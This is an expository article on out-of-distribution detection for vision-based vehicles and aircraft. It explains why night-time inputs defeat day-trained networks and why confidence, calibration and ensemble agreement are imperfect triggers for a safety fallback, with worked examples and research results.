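# Out-of-distribution detection as a trigger for fallback: confident networks and night-time inputs

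## A network trained by day and used at night

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a system is running, that an input is unlike the system's training data. It matters a good deal for machines that steer by camera, such as the simulated aircraft in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023). The aircraft taxis down a runway at a steady speed while a neural network uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and the direction of the runway. A controller uses those two estimates to steer. The researchers trained the network on 40,000 labelled images, all from a clear morning.

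Suppose the same aircraft taxis after dark. The network still returns two numbers, as it did in the morning, because it has no output that means "unable to tell". The numbers may look ordinary, say a metre left of centre and two degrees off. No fault light comes on, because no sensor has broken and the program is running as written. The numbers might be right, but nobody has any evidence that they are.

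### What training and testing establish

A neural network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from pairs, each consisting of an input $x$ (an image) and the correct answer $y$ (here the aircraft's true offset and heading). A computer runs an image through the formula, measures with a loss function $l$ how far the output $f(x)$ lies from $y$, and nudges the weights so that the loss shrinks a little. It repeats this over many batches of images until the average loss on the $n$ training examples is small:

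$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(x_i, y_i, f(x_i))$$

Nobody gives the network a rule such as "find the painted line and measure its slant". In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give this as one reason such systems are hard to certify, since developers who supply examples instead of a specification cannot say precisely where the system stops working. Many different rules fit 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. One might depend on the paint of the centre line, another on the contrast between sunlit concrete and grass. Both give the same answers on morning images, so training does not favour the one that would still work at night.

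A small training loss proves little by itself, since a flexible enough network could simply store the answers. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares this to a student who memorises last year's exam and freezes at a fresh question. Engineers therefore hold some examples back as a test set. What they want to know is the generalization error, the average loss over an endless supply of new examples from the distribution $P$ that produced the training data:

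$$R = E_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,l(x, y, f(x))\,]$$

Nobody can compute $R$ exactly, but the held-out examples give a fair estimate of it, as a random sample of voters does for an election. This estimate depends on both sets being drawn independently from the same distribution. According to the textbook, if the distribution changes between training and use, we can't conclude anything about generalization without a further assumption.

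The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training data came, together with how often each kind appears. For the runway network, it consists of clear mornings and contains no darkness. Ordinary practice tends to hide such a gap. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) point out in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that developers usually split one large dataset into a training part and a test part, so anything missing from the first is missing from the second too. High accuracy on held-out morning images therefore doesn't show how well the network performs at night. Testing it on ten times as many images from the same mornings would only measure its morning accuracy more precisely.

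*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for use in cars with the help of images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned the texture. The chapter also retells a story, quite possibly a legend, about an army classifier for detecting tanks in a forest. The photographs without tanks were taken in the early morning and those with tanks at noon, so the classifier learned to sort the pictures by their shadows. Whether or not this happened, the mechanism is an ordinary one. The light was a reliable clue in the training pictures and in any test pictures from the same two sessions.

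### A change of light and a new kind of object

In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) give the example closest to the runway case: engineers train a delivery drone's vision model on daytime images and then fly the drone at night. This is a covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable). The distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, while $p(y \mid x)$, the relation between an input and its correct answer, stays the same. If an aircraft is two metres left of the centre line, the pixels differ between noon and midnight, but the correct answer is still two metres left.

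The second half of that definition excludes changes that no inspection of the inputs could reveal. The textbook's example is a world where all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats", while the photographs stay the same. Under covariate shift, the change is in the inputs, so a detector that examines them at least has something to find. The definition leaves open whether a night image still holds enough detail for any method to recover the right answer.

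Knowing that only the inputs have shifted does not repair the network. The standard statistical correction gives each training example a weight

$$\beta(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

and trains again, so that examples which are common in use but rare in the training set count for more. This can help when the training set contains a little dusk and the aircraft will meet a lot of it. Where the training set contains no night at all, the denominator is zero, the weight is infinite, and there is no example to attach it to. The engineers have to collect night images, or else the system has to notice the night and do something other than trust the network.

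A new kind of object poses a different problem from darkness. Ferreira and colleagues describe a network that labels every part of a street scene from a fixed list of classes. A dog crosses the road, but "dog" is not on the list, so any label the network gives those pixels is wrong, however good the light. An alarm about the dog is therefore justified whatever the network outputs. At night, the correct label is still on the list and the network may well give it, so an alarm about the dark is harder to judge.

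Researchers disagree about whether "out-of-distribution" should cover both cases. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories ("semantic shift") and covariate shift as two independent ways an image can differ from the training data. But work on out-of-distribution detection usually looks only for new classes. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detectors for image classifiers, follows that convention and counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier should still recognise as a dog.

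That convention suits classifiers, but it is wrong for the aircraft, because a detector that raised no alarm all night would count as correct. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies runway detection during landing, includes both kinds of change, and Ferreira and colleagues list night and sunset among the threats that a monitor should address. This wider usage suits vehicles. It defines an out-of-distribution (OOD) input as any input from a different source or condition than the training data, including night. A detector's success at spotting new classes is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave at night.

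### From the camera to the fallback

The aircraft cannot measure the network's error directly during operation. It would need an independent and exact reading of its position, and if it had one, it would not need the network. A detector therefore has to use a substitute for the error.

The arrangement in the taxiing experiment is typical. Each camera image goes to both the network, which estimates the aircraft's position, and a detector, which computes a single number called the OOD score $S(x)$. The score is meant to be higher the less the image resembles the training data. In its simplest form, a runtime monitor compares the score with a threshold $\lambda$ and raises an alarm when $S(x) > \lambda$. The alarm hands control to a fallback, which is behaviour that engineers programmed in advance. For the aircraft, this means braking to a stop with the help of a speed measurement that does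 not come from the camera. Rahman and colleagues mention other possible fallbacks, such as a simpler and safer system or a human operator. A fallback can also create new dangers. The delivery drone should land when its vision becomes unreliable, but landing on a busy road would be dangerous.

The fallback is meant to prevent harm from wrong answers, but the score that triggers it measures how unfamiliar an image is. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some OOD inputs are harmless and that harmful inputs can also be in-distribution. A network may read a floodlit runway correctly at night and misread one on a clear morning. The inputs that a particular network handles correctly make up its model scope, which need not match its training distribution. The table therefore sorts 1,000 images by whether the network's answer is right and whether the monitor raises an alarm. The figures are invented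 to show how the counting works.

| | No alarm, network stays in control | Alarm, fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| **Network's answer is right** | 810 (normal service) | 90 (false alarms) |
| **Network's answer is wrong** | 20 (misses) | 80 (errors caught) |

Dario and colleagues divide such counts by the total number of images. The errors caught give a "safety gain" of 0.08, the misses a "residual hazard" of 0.02, and the false alarms an "availability cost" of 0.09. The gain and the hazard add up to 0.10, which is the network's error rate without a monitor. Availability is the share of time a system delivers its service rather than its fallback. In the table, the network stays in control for 830 of the 1,000 images. The 80 justified alarms also interrupt the service, but Dario and colleagues count only the 90 needless ones toward the availability cost.

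Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) say in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that a good monitor makes a system safer without making it less available. In practice, the threshold trades safety against availability. Lowering $\lambda$ moves images from the left column to the right in both rows, so misses fall and false alarms rise. A monitor that always raises the alarm never misses an error, but the aircraft can't operate. A miss rate is therefore close to meaningless without the matching false-alarm rate. Guerin and colleagues also allow for false alarms that reduce safety. One could, for instance, make an aircraft stop on a runway where another is about to land.

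The engineers also have to decide what counts as "wrong". A position estimate is never exactly correct, so they have to choose how large an error they can tolerate. Some errors also matter far more than others. For the drone, failing to detect a nearby tree is more serious than failing to detect a distant bird, although each adds one to a simple count of errors.

Counting by image can also make false alarms seem rarer than they are in use. With a camera that takes ten images a second, one false alarm per thousand images means one every hundred seconds of taxiing, and the first is enough to end the trip. The taxiing experiment instead counts whole runs down the runway. A false alarm is a run in which the fallback takes over although the position error never exceeds its tolerance. A miss is a run in which the error exceeds the tolerance before any alarm sounds, so a run with a late warning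 still counts as a miss.

Errors also cluster, because a single trip tends to have one kind of weather and light, whereas developers typically train on shuffled images from many trips. A network that misreads one image in a hundred overall may make scattered errors, which a controller can often tolerate, or it may misread nearly every image on a single dark evening.

### Two reasons to leave the network in control

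A network trained by day may be 99 per cent confident in its answers at night, and those answers may be consistent, but neither fact settles whether it can be trusted there. Confidence is the probability the network attaches to the class it chooses. Its answers are consistent if they agree from one frame to the next, across slightly altered copies of an image, or with the answers of other networks. Because these checks are not enough, the system still needs a separate way to detect unfamiliar inputs and trigger a fallback.

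The other objection concerns what the alarm adds. When the score crosses the threshold, no component has failed and nobody has seen an error. The system appears to be working, and the only evidence against it is that the image looks unlike the training images. Responding to the alarm means giving up a service that may have been fine and switching to a fallback with its own drawbacks and hazards. Whether such an alarm should override a system that appears to work depends partly on how well the score tracks real errors, and partly on how the harm of a needless stop compares with the harm of steering by a wrong position.

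## Why high confidence does not show that a network is right

The runway network returns an offset and an angle, with no indication of how sure it is. Many other networks are classifiers, which pick an answer from a fixed list and attach a confidence percentage to it. A system can slow down or stop when that percentage drops at night, but this works only up to a point. Because of how a classifier computes the percentage, it can be 99 per cent confident about an image that looks like nothing in its training data.

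### How a network computes its confidence

Take a classifier that labels small patches of a runway image as either "paint" or "grass". Its early layers turn the pixels into features, numbers that measure (roughly) how much of some edge, colour or texture the patch contains. Its last layer adds up the features with different weights for each class, which gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

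$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The confidence is the largest of these numbers. With only two classes, the formula simplifies to

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

so the confidence depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3 per cent.

Softmax percentages depend only on the differences between raw scores, so scores of 6 for paint and 1 for grass give paint 99.3 per cent, and so do scores of −40 and −45. If very low scores mean that an image patch fits a class badly, the second patch fits neither class, but the percentage doesn't show this. The percentages add up to 100 over the listed classes, so "paint, 99.3 per cent" means only that paint fits much better than grass. No step of the calculation compares the patch with the training images.

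Softmax estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each answer given the image. Whether the image is familiar depends on $p(x)$, the distribution of images. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, use this distinction to separate ordinary classifiers from generative models, which learn the distribution of the data. Training a classifier raises the probability it gives to the correct answer on the training images, but does not directly limit its confidence on kinds of images missing from the training set.

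### Confidence far from the training data

The gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy can grow as inputs become less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU is an operation that replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive number unchanged. The other steps in a simple ReLU network are weighted sums.

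For any input, some of the ReLUs pass their number on and the others output zero. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which simplifies to a single linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$. If the input changes enough to switch one of the ReLUs, a different $V$ and $a$ apply. The possible inputs therefore fall into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula.

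Now multiply every number in an input $x$ by a factor $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow, so that the input moves outward along a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A line that has left a region therefore can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region the score for class $k$ is

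$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. The constant $a_k$ stays the same while the first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The gap between the leading class and every other class grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 1.

Suppose that $v_k \cdot x$ is 0.3 for paint and 0.1 for grass, and ignore the constants. At $\alpha = 5$ the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73 per cent. At $\alpha = 25$ the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3 per cent, and at $\alpha = 50$ the confidence is 99.995 per cent. Scaling makes the input's numbers larger without making the input any more like paint. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical rows in $V$, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. They also scaled up images of random noise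 until a classifier was 99.9 per cent confident. The median scaling factor needed was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits.

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number $T$, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out images. With two classes and $T = 2$, a gap of 5 between the scores becomes 2.5, and the confidence falls from 99.3 to 92.4 per cent. This can't fix the problem above, because a gap that grows without limit still does so after division by 2. The input just has to be larger to produce the same confidence. Even for ordinary inputs, temperature scaling with two classes never changes which of two images has the higher confidence. If a misread night image had a higher confidence than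 a correctly read day image, it still does after the rescaling, so no confidence threshold will reject the first and keep the second.

Radial-basis networks, an older design, behave differently. Their score for each class is a sum over the training examples $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Each term in the formula shrinks towards zero as the input moves away from that term's training example. When the input is far from all the training examples, every class has a score near zero. The scores are then nearly equal, so with ten classes the confidence falls to about 10 per cent. Unlike the ReLU formula, this one includes distance from the training data.

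Hein and colleagues called getting a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem. Rashid and colleagues later offered one by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and computing its score from the squares of the features, so that it eventually outgrows all the other scores. They also point out that the theorem does not apply to some existing networks. Layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size, keeps the raw scores within fixed limits. This stops the gap between scores from growing forever, but a gap of 10 would still allow a confidence of 99.995 per cent.

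The theorem shows that confidence does not have to fall as inputs become less familiar, but it does not by itself explain errors at night. Pixel values run between fixed limits, usually 0 and 1, so a camera cannot deliver an image eight times brighter than white. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't directly apply to images. Night also makes most pixels darker, while the theorem is about scaling them up.

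Hein and colleagues also tested valid images, which are closer to night-time input. When they brought the scaled-up noise back within the range of real pixels, the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95 per cent confident on 99.9 per cent of it. The same network averaged 95 per cent confidence on its own test photographs and 80 per cent on photographs of house numbers, where none of its ten answers could be right. They then trained a network to be unsure about noise. Its average confidence on house numbers dropped to 26 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. On CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs with other labels, its confidence was still 76 per cent. A street at night has the same layout and much the same objects as the street by day, so night-time input is probably more like the CIFAR-100 case than the noise case.

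### What goes wrong at night

Night causes errors by changing the visual features. In *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020) list underexposure, sensor noise and motion blur among the causes of corrupted features, and add that artificial lamps light a scene in quite different patterns from the sun.

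Here is an invented example of how this produces a confident error. By day, a feature that measures long bright edges is a good sign of painted lines, so training gives it a weight that is 2 higher for paint than for grass. At night, a lamp shines on a strip of wet grass, and the reflection gives the feature a value of 2.5. This adds 5 to the score for paint relative to grass, and unless other features offset it, the network labels the grass "paint" with 99.3 per cent confidence. The arithmetic is correct, but the feature is no longer a reliable sign of paint.

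Something like this seems to happen in real networks. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) maps which parts of an image drove the answer and traces confident errors on shifted images to meaningless noisy patterns. In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of object detectors used in unfamiliar conditions, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) describe features in which the style of the image obscures its content, so that objects no longer stand out from the background. They also explain how errors spread through a detector. Many detectors first propose places where an object might be and then label each one. If the first stage proposes nothing where a pedestrian is standing, the second stage has nothing to label there, so the detector produces no low-confidence answer that could reveal the error.

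Unfamiliar inputs do not always raise confidence. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant, which tends to be close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. In a classifier this usually lowers confidence, as it should, but in the runway network it could be dangerous. If the training images showed the aircraft equally often on both sides of the centre line, the best guess without seeing the image is an offset of about zero. An aircraft close to the edge of a dark runway might then get a steady reading that it was in the middle.

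The best-known measurements of a day-trained network at night come from Dark Zurich, a dataset built by Sakaridis and colleagues. They drove the same laps of the city by day, at twilight and after dark with a camera on the windscreen. The task was semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel one of 19 labels, such as road, sky or person. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019) introduced the dataset with 151 annotated night images, and the 2020 study raised this to 201.

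Because people also have trouble with night images, each annotator first marked the regions she could not identify with certainty from the night image alone. She then used a daytime photograph from almost the same spot to label as much of those regions as she could. About a quarter of all the labelled pixels are in these regions. Sakaridis and colleagues found severe labelling errors in about 70 per cent of the 345 annotated night images in BDD100K, a large driving dataset labelled without such care. Its annotators had often labelled the night sky as building.

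These studies score networks by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotator gave that label, divided by the number that at least one of them did. The mIoU is the average over all classes. Two networks trained on daytime streets scored 28.5 and 28.8 per cent. Sakaridis and colleagues adapted the first of these to the dark, using unlabelled twilight and night images together with daytime images that they had restyled to look dark. The adapted network scored 42.5 per cent on the same test images. This is still poor, but the improvement shows that the night images contained usable detail that the day-trained network had misread.

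Brightening the night images before giving them to the day-trained network lowered its score. Three methods of enhancing contrast and light reduced it from 28.5 per cent to between 17.9 and 23.0, and a program that redrew night images as daytime ones reduced it to 7.2. The processed images look clearer to a person but still differ from real daytime images, so they are another unfamiliar kind of input for the network.

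Adaptation has improved since then. Both *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) and *Ultra* (2026) report a state-of-the-art score of 52.8 per cent on Dark Zurich's validation images. The 2020 scores came from different images, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The new scores are also for networks adapted to night-time images, so the improvement doesn't help a network trained only on daytime images.

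### Calibration by day and by night

Low accuracy at night would be easier to live with if confidence fell along with it. A network is well calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with 60 per cent confidence, about 60 per cent are right, and likewise for every other level. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $b$ by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

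$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers at night. It gives 600 with 95 per cent confidence, and 70 per cent of those are right. It gives the other 400 with 60 per cent confidence, and half of those are right. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is $0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.19$, or 19 percentage points.

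Softmax outputs obey the rules of probability, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out that this does not make them well calibrated, and that a well-calibrated network can lose its calibration when conditions change. Calibration depends on the mix of images as well as on the network. Suppose that by day, half of the images given 90 per cent confidence are clear, and the network is always right about them, while the other half are ambiguous, and it is right about 80 per cent of them. Its overall accuracy on these images is 90 per cent, which matches its confidence. If only the ambiguous kind appears at night, the network is right 80 per cent of the time but still reports 90 per cent confidence.

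*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows that calibration survives a covariate shift if and only if the images that receive a given confidence have, on average, the same true probabilities for each label before and after the shift. A network can therefore stay calibrated even when its images look different. But in practice the condition often fails badly, and nobody can check it directly without the correct labels for the shifted images.

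One of their tests used a small classifier, LeNet-5, trained on two collections of handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers. Both tasks involve the same ten digits, so the correct answer was always among the classifier's options. The calibration error was 61.9 per cent, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 61.3. Their own method reduced it to 21.5 per cent by using unlabelled house-number images. When they also trained with the correct labels for those images, the error was about 1 per cent. The obstacle is therefore mainly a lack of information about the new conditions, and a car driving at night for the first time has no such information in advance.

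*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that calibration can get worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up, though larger networks and larger training sets tend to improve both. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, reports that methods for recalibrating a network without labels from the new conditions often fail when those conditions differ greatly from the original ones. Better training helps to some extent. The method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had a lower calibration error than most of its rivals at every level of artificial corruption on two standard image collections.

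A badly calibrated network's confidence can still be useful if it ranks the network's answers correctly. For example, a network that reports 95 per cent when it should report 70, and 80 when it should report 40, still gives the higher figure to the answer more likely to be right. Sakaridis and colleagues tested whether confidence is useful in this way at night by letting networks discard every pixel label whose confidence fell below a threshold. Their modified score counts a discarded pixel as correct if the annotator could not read that region either, and as an error if she could. With the best threshold, the score rose by 2 to 3 points for all four networks, including the one trained only on daytime images. So the networks were generally less confident in regions that people could not read either.

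That gain is modest, and the best threshold came from the test images, whereas a car would need one fixed in advance. A network also scores better for recognising unreadable regions, which is different from recognising its own mistakes. If it confidently mislabels a clearly visible pedestrian, discarding uncertain labels does not remove the error.

Confident errors can cancel the benefit of discarding low-confidence answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers tested networks that interpret satellite images and discarded the 10 per cent of answers with the lowest confidence. On normal images, this raised accuracy among the remaining answers. As the images became more distorted, the gain shrank to zero. For the most overconfident networks it turned negative, meaning that the discarded answers were right more often than the ones kept.

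A recent experiment found the same weakness in a small physical car that steers by camera. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) drove the car around an indoor track about 20 metres long. From a single camera image, a network predicted the probability that the car would still be safely near the middle of its lane up to 50 frames later. An overhead camera, which the car could not use, supplied the correct answers. The researchers trained the network in normal light, then tested it on 4,858 frames from runs in which they darkened the whole camera image.

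The predictions were measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen safe frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Averaged over the prediction distances, the AUROC fell from 0.944 in normal light to 0.676 in the dark. For predictions 50 frames ahead it was 0.547, which makes them nearly useless. This drop came from uniform darkening alone, without the lamps and glare of a real street at night, so the test captures only part of the problem.

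The calibration error in the dark was 0.365, and temperature scaling lowered it to 0.305. Mao and colleagues lowered it to 0.165 by making the temperature depend on how unfamiliar the image was. They used a second network, trained to compress and rebuild normal images, which rebuilds strange ones badly. The size of its error sets the temperature, so a worse reconstruction moves the reported probability closer to 50 per cent. They also averaged the prediction over slightly altered copies of each image. They fitted the correction on other kinds of distortion, such as fog and frost, and used darkened images only in the test.

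A lower calibration error does not mean that the network can now tell safe frames from unsafe ones. About 63 per cent of the dark frames were safe, so a program that gave every frame a 63 per cent chance of being safe would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless as a warning. More tellingly, when Mao and colleagues used the network's confidence to separate dark frames from normal ones, the AUROC was 0.534, where 0.5 is chance. Reconstruction error, which is computed from the image rather than the network's answer, reached 0.899.

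## Why consistent outputs can still be wrong

Besides using a network's confidence, a system can check whether its answers agree across successive frames, altered copies of an image, several networks or different kinds of sensor. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are correct if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### What an agreement is worth

Suppose two classifiers label night images as "clear" or "blocked", and each is wrong on 20 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the images and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. Because there are only two labels, the classifiers also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 68 per cent of the images. When they agree, they are right 64/68 ≈ 94 per cent of the time.

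If they err on the same images instead, they always agree, and the agreed answer is right only 80 per cent of the time, no better than either classifier alone. Real pairs usually fall somewhere between. If both are wrong on a share $q$ of the images, both are right on a share $0.6 + q$, and

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.6 + q}{0.6 + 2q}$$

| Both wrong ($q$) | They agree | Agreed answers that are right | First classifier's errors exposed by disagreement |
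|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% | 80% |
| 10% | 80% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Odds make the reason clearer. Before anyone consults the second classifier, the odds that the first is right are 4 to 1. An agreement multiplies those odds by

$$\frac{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first right})}{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first wrong})}$$

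Suppose two classifiers each choose between two classes and are right 80 per cent of the time. The odds that the first is right are 4 to 1. If the second agrees, those odds are multiplied by the probability of agreement when the first is right divided by the probability of agreement when it is wrong. If their errors are independent, this ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the odds rise to 16 to 1. If their errors are identical, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A second classifier that is right only 70 per cent of the time, but errs independently, still raises the probability that the first is right from 80 to about 90 per cent when they agree, so it is a better check than a more accurate classifier that repeats the first one's mistakes.

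Engineers can measure how often errors coincide on daytime images, which they have labelled. But errors that are independent by day may coincide at night, when one cause affects every image.

### Successive frames and altered copies

A trained network is a fixed formula, and at ten images a second, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so its outputs usually are too. Agreement across frames therefore makes a momentary fault such as a burst of sensor noise or a flash of glare unlikely, but it does not rule out a cause that lasts. If a lamp's reflection on wet grass looks like paint in one frame, it will probably look like paint in the next twenty. A runway network whose output settles near a constant in the dark would also pass this check, with an offset of zero in every frame.

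A stricter check compares each camera estimate of position with a prediction based on wheel speed and steering angle. This would expose the frozen estimate, which would stay the same even when the prediction had moved half a metre to the left. It would miss an estimate that is always two metres too far to the right, because the changes from frame to frame would still be correct.

The system can also run the network on mirrored, cropped or slightly brightened copies of the image. If the answers match, the result probably doesn't depend on a few pixels or on the exact framing. But every copy of a night image lacks the same detail and contains the same reflection, so the network can make the same mistake on all of them. Developers also often train networks on altered copies so that such changes don't affect the answer, which means some of the agreement comes from training.

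A related method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times, each time with a random part switched off. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, consider both methods weaker substitutes for a set of different models, since all the answers come from a single trained network. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, applied dropout to the last stage of a system that plans a car's path. They used the spread of the planned end points to identify paths that would come within a metre of another road user, with an AUROC of 0.64 (0.5 is chance).

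### Several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks, called members, trained separately to do the same task. The members typically have the same design and training data, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. When they agree, their answer is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, give a simple model of what agreement leaves open. Member $m$ of the ensemble produces the raw score

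$$a_m = y\mu + u + \varepsilon_m$$

where $y$ is the correct answer (+1 or −1), $\mu$ is the strength of the genuine signal, $u$ is an error that all members share, and $\varepsilon_m$ is noise peculiar to one member. Disagreement depends on how far each score lies from the average score $\bar a$:

$$a_m - \bar a = \varepsilon_m - \bar\varepsilon$$

The shared error has cancelled out. It could be large enough to reverse every member's answer without changing the differences between their scores.

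Adding members doesn't reduce the shared error $u$ either. If $u$ has variance $s^2$ and the noise has variance $\tau^2$, the error in the average score of $M$ members has variance $s^2 + \tau^2/M$. With $\mu = 1$, $s = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.3$, one network is wrong 4.3 per cent of the time, three together 2.9 per cent and fifty 2.3 per cent, and adding more barely lowers the rate further. *DeepBooTS* (2025), a paper on forecasting, similarly notes that if all the models share a bias, their average has it too.

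Bernardino and Aparicio also simulated a reviewer who can check only the most doubtful 10 per cent of cases. Ranking cases by disagreement alone found 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than ranking them by the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The simulation assumes a shared error, so it cannot be used to estimate how large that error is in real networks.

In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) proposed asking a person for help when two systems disagree. They ran two well-known image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The first was wrong on 25.2 per cent of the images and the second on 29.0 per cent, and they disagreed on 23.3 per cent. If a person labelled all the disputed images correctly, the first system's error rate would fall to 10.7 per cent. Correctly labelling the same number of randomly chosen images would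 lower it only to 19.3 per cent.

That is a substantial gain, but the remaining 10.7 per cent are images on which both classifiers gave the same wrong label. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 7.3 per cent of the images, and they would rarely have chosen the same wrong label out of a thousand. The two classifiers had different designs, and the images were ordinary photographs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar overlap in errors among language models, with more overlap among the more accurate ones.

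Fridman and colleagues then applied the idea to Tesla's first-generation Autopilot to predict disengagements, the moments when the driver or the system ended automated steering. They had 6,500 examples. They trained a second network to steer from camera images and compared its steering angle with Autopilot's. The alarm was raised when the average difference over one second reached about 3.3 degrees. It classified one-second windows with 90.4 per cent accuracy.

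Fridman and colleagues drew half of those windows from driving around disengagements and half from other driving, but disengagements are rare on the road. Suppose that 10 windows in every 1,000 come just before a disengagement, and that the alarm is wrong 9.6 per cent of the time on both kinds of window. It would then catch 9 of the 10 but also sound in 95 of the other 990. The second network's independence is also questionable, because it learned from 420 hours of driving with Autopilot in control, which included any mistake that Autopilot made regularly without the driver stepping in.

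In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) provided better evidence for ensembles in unfamiliar conditions. They trained an ensemble to imitate expert driving in one simulated town, then tested it on roundabouts, hills and odd-angled turns absent from that town. They measured disagreement as the variance of the logarithms of the probabilities that the ensemble's members assigned to a proposed path. They found that this variance, recorded four seconds before each of 50 crashes, was a useful warning, while the probability that a single model assigned to its own path was not.

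They also used the ensemble to choose safer paths. They rated each path by the lowest score any member gave it, then picked the path with the highest rating. This raised the success rate from 74 to 87 per cent on the turns, from 70 to 88 per cent on the hills and from 20 to 42 per cent on the roundabouts. The car still failed on most roundabout runs. The test gave the car unfamiliar road shapes but no dark scenes.

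Recent studies also find that disagreement among networks can reveal a change in conditions. Shet and colleagues trained three networks to outline tumours in brain scans and then degraded the scans. Under severe uneven brightness, a single network's uncertainty rose by about 5 per cent, while disagreement among the three rose by about 23 per cent. Under severe blur, disagreement rose by 31 per cent. Disagreement was more useful for detecting degraded scans than for locating errors within them, and it became less useful for locating errors as the degradation increased. In climate prediction, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found that disagreement reliably signalled growing errors as simulated warming moved conditions away from the training data.

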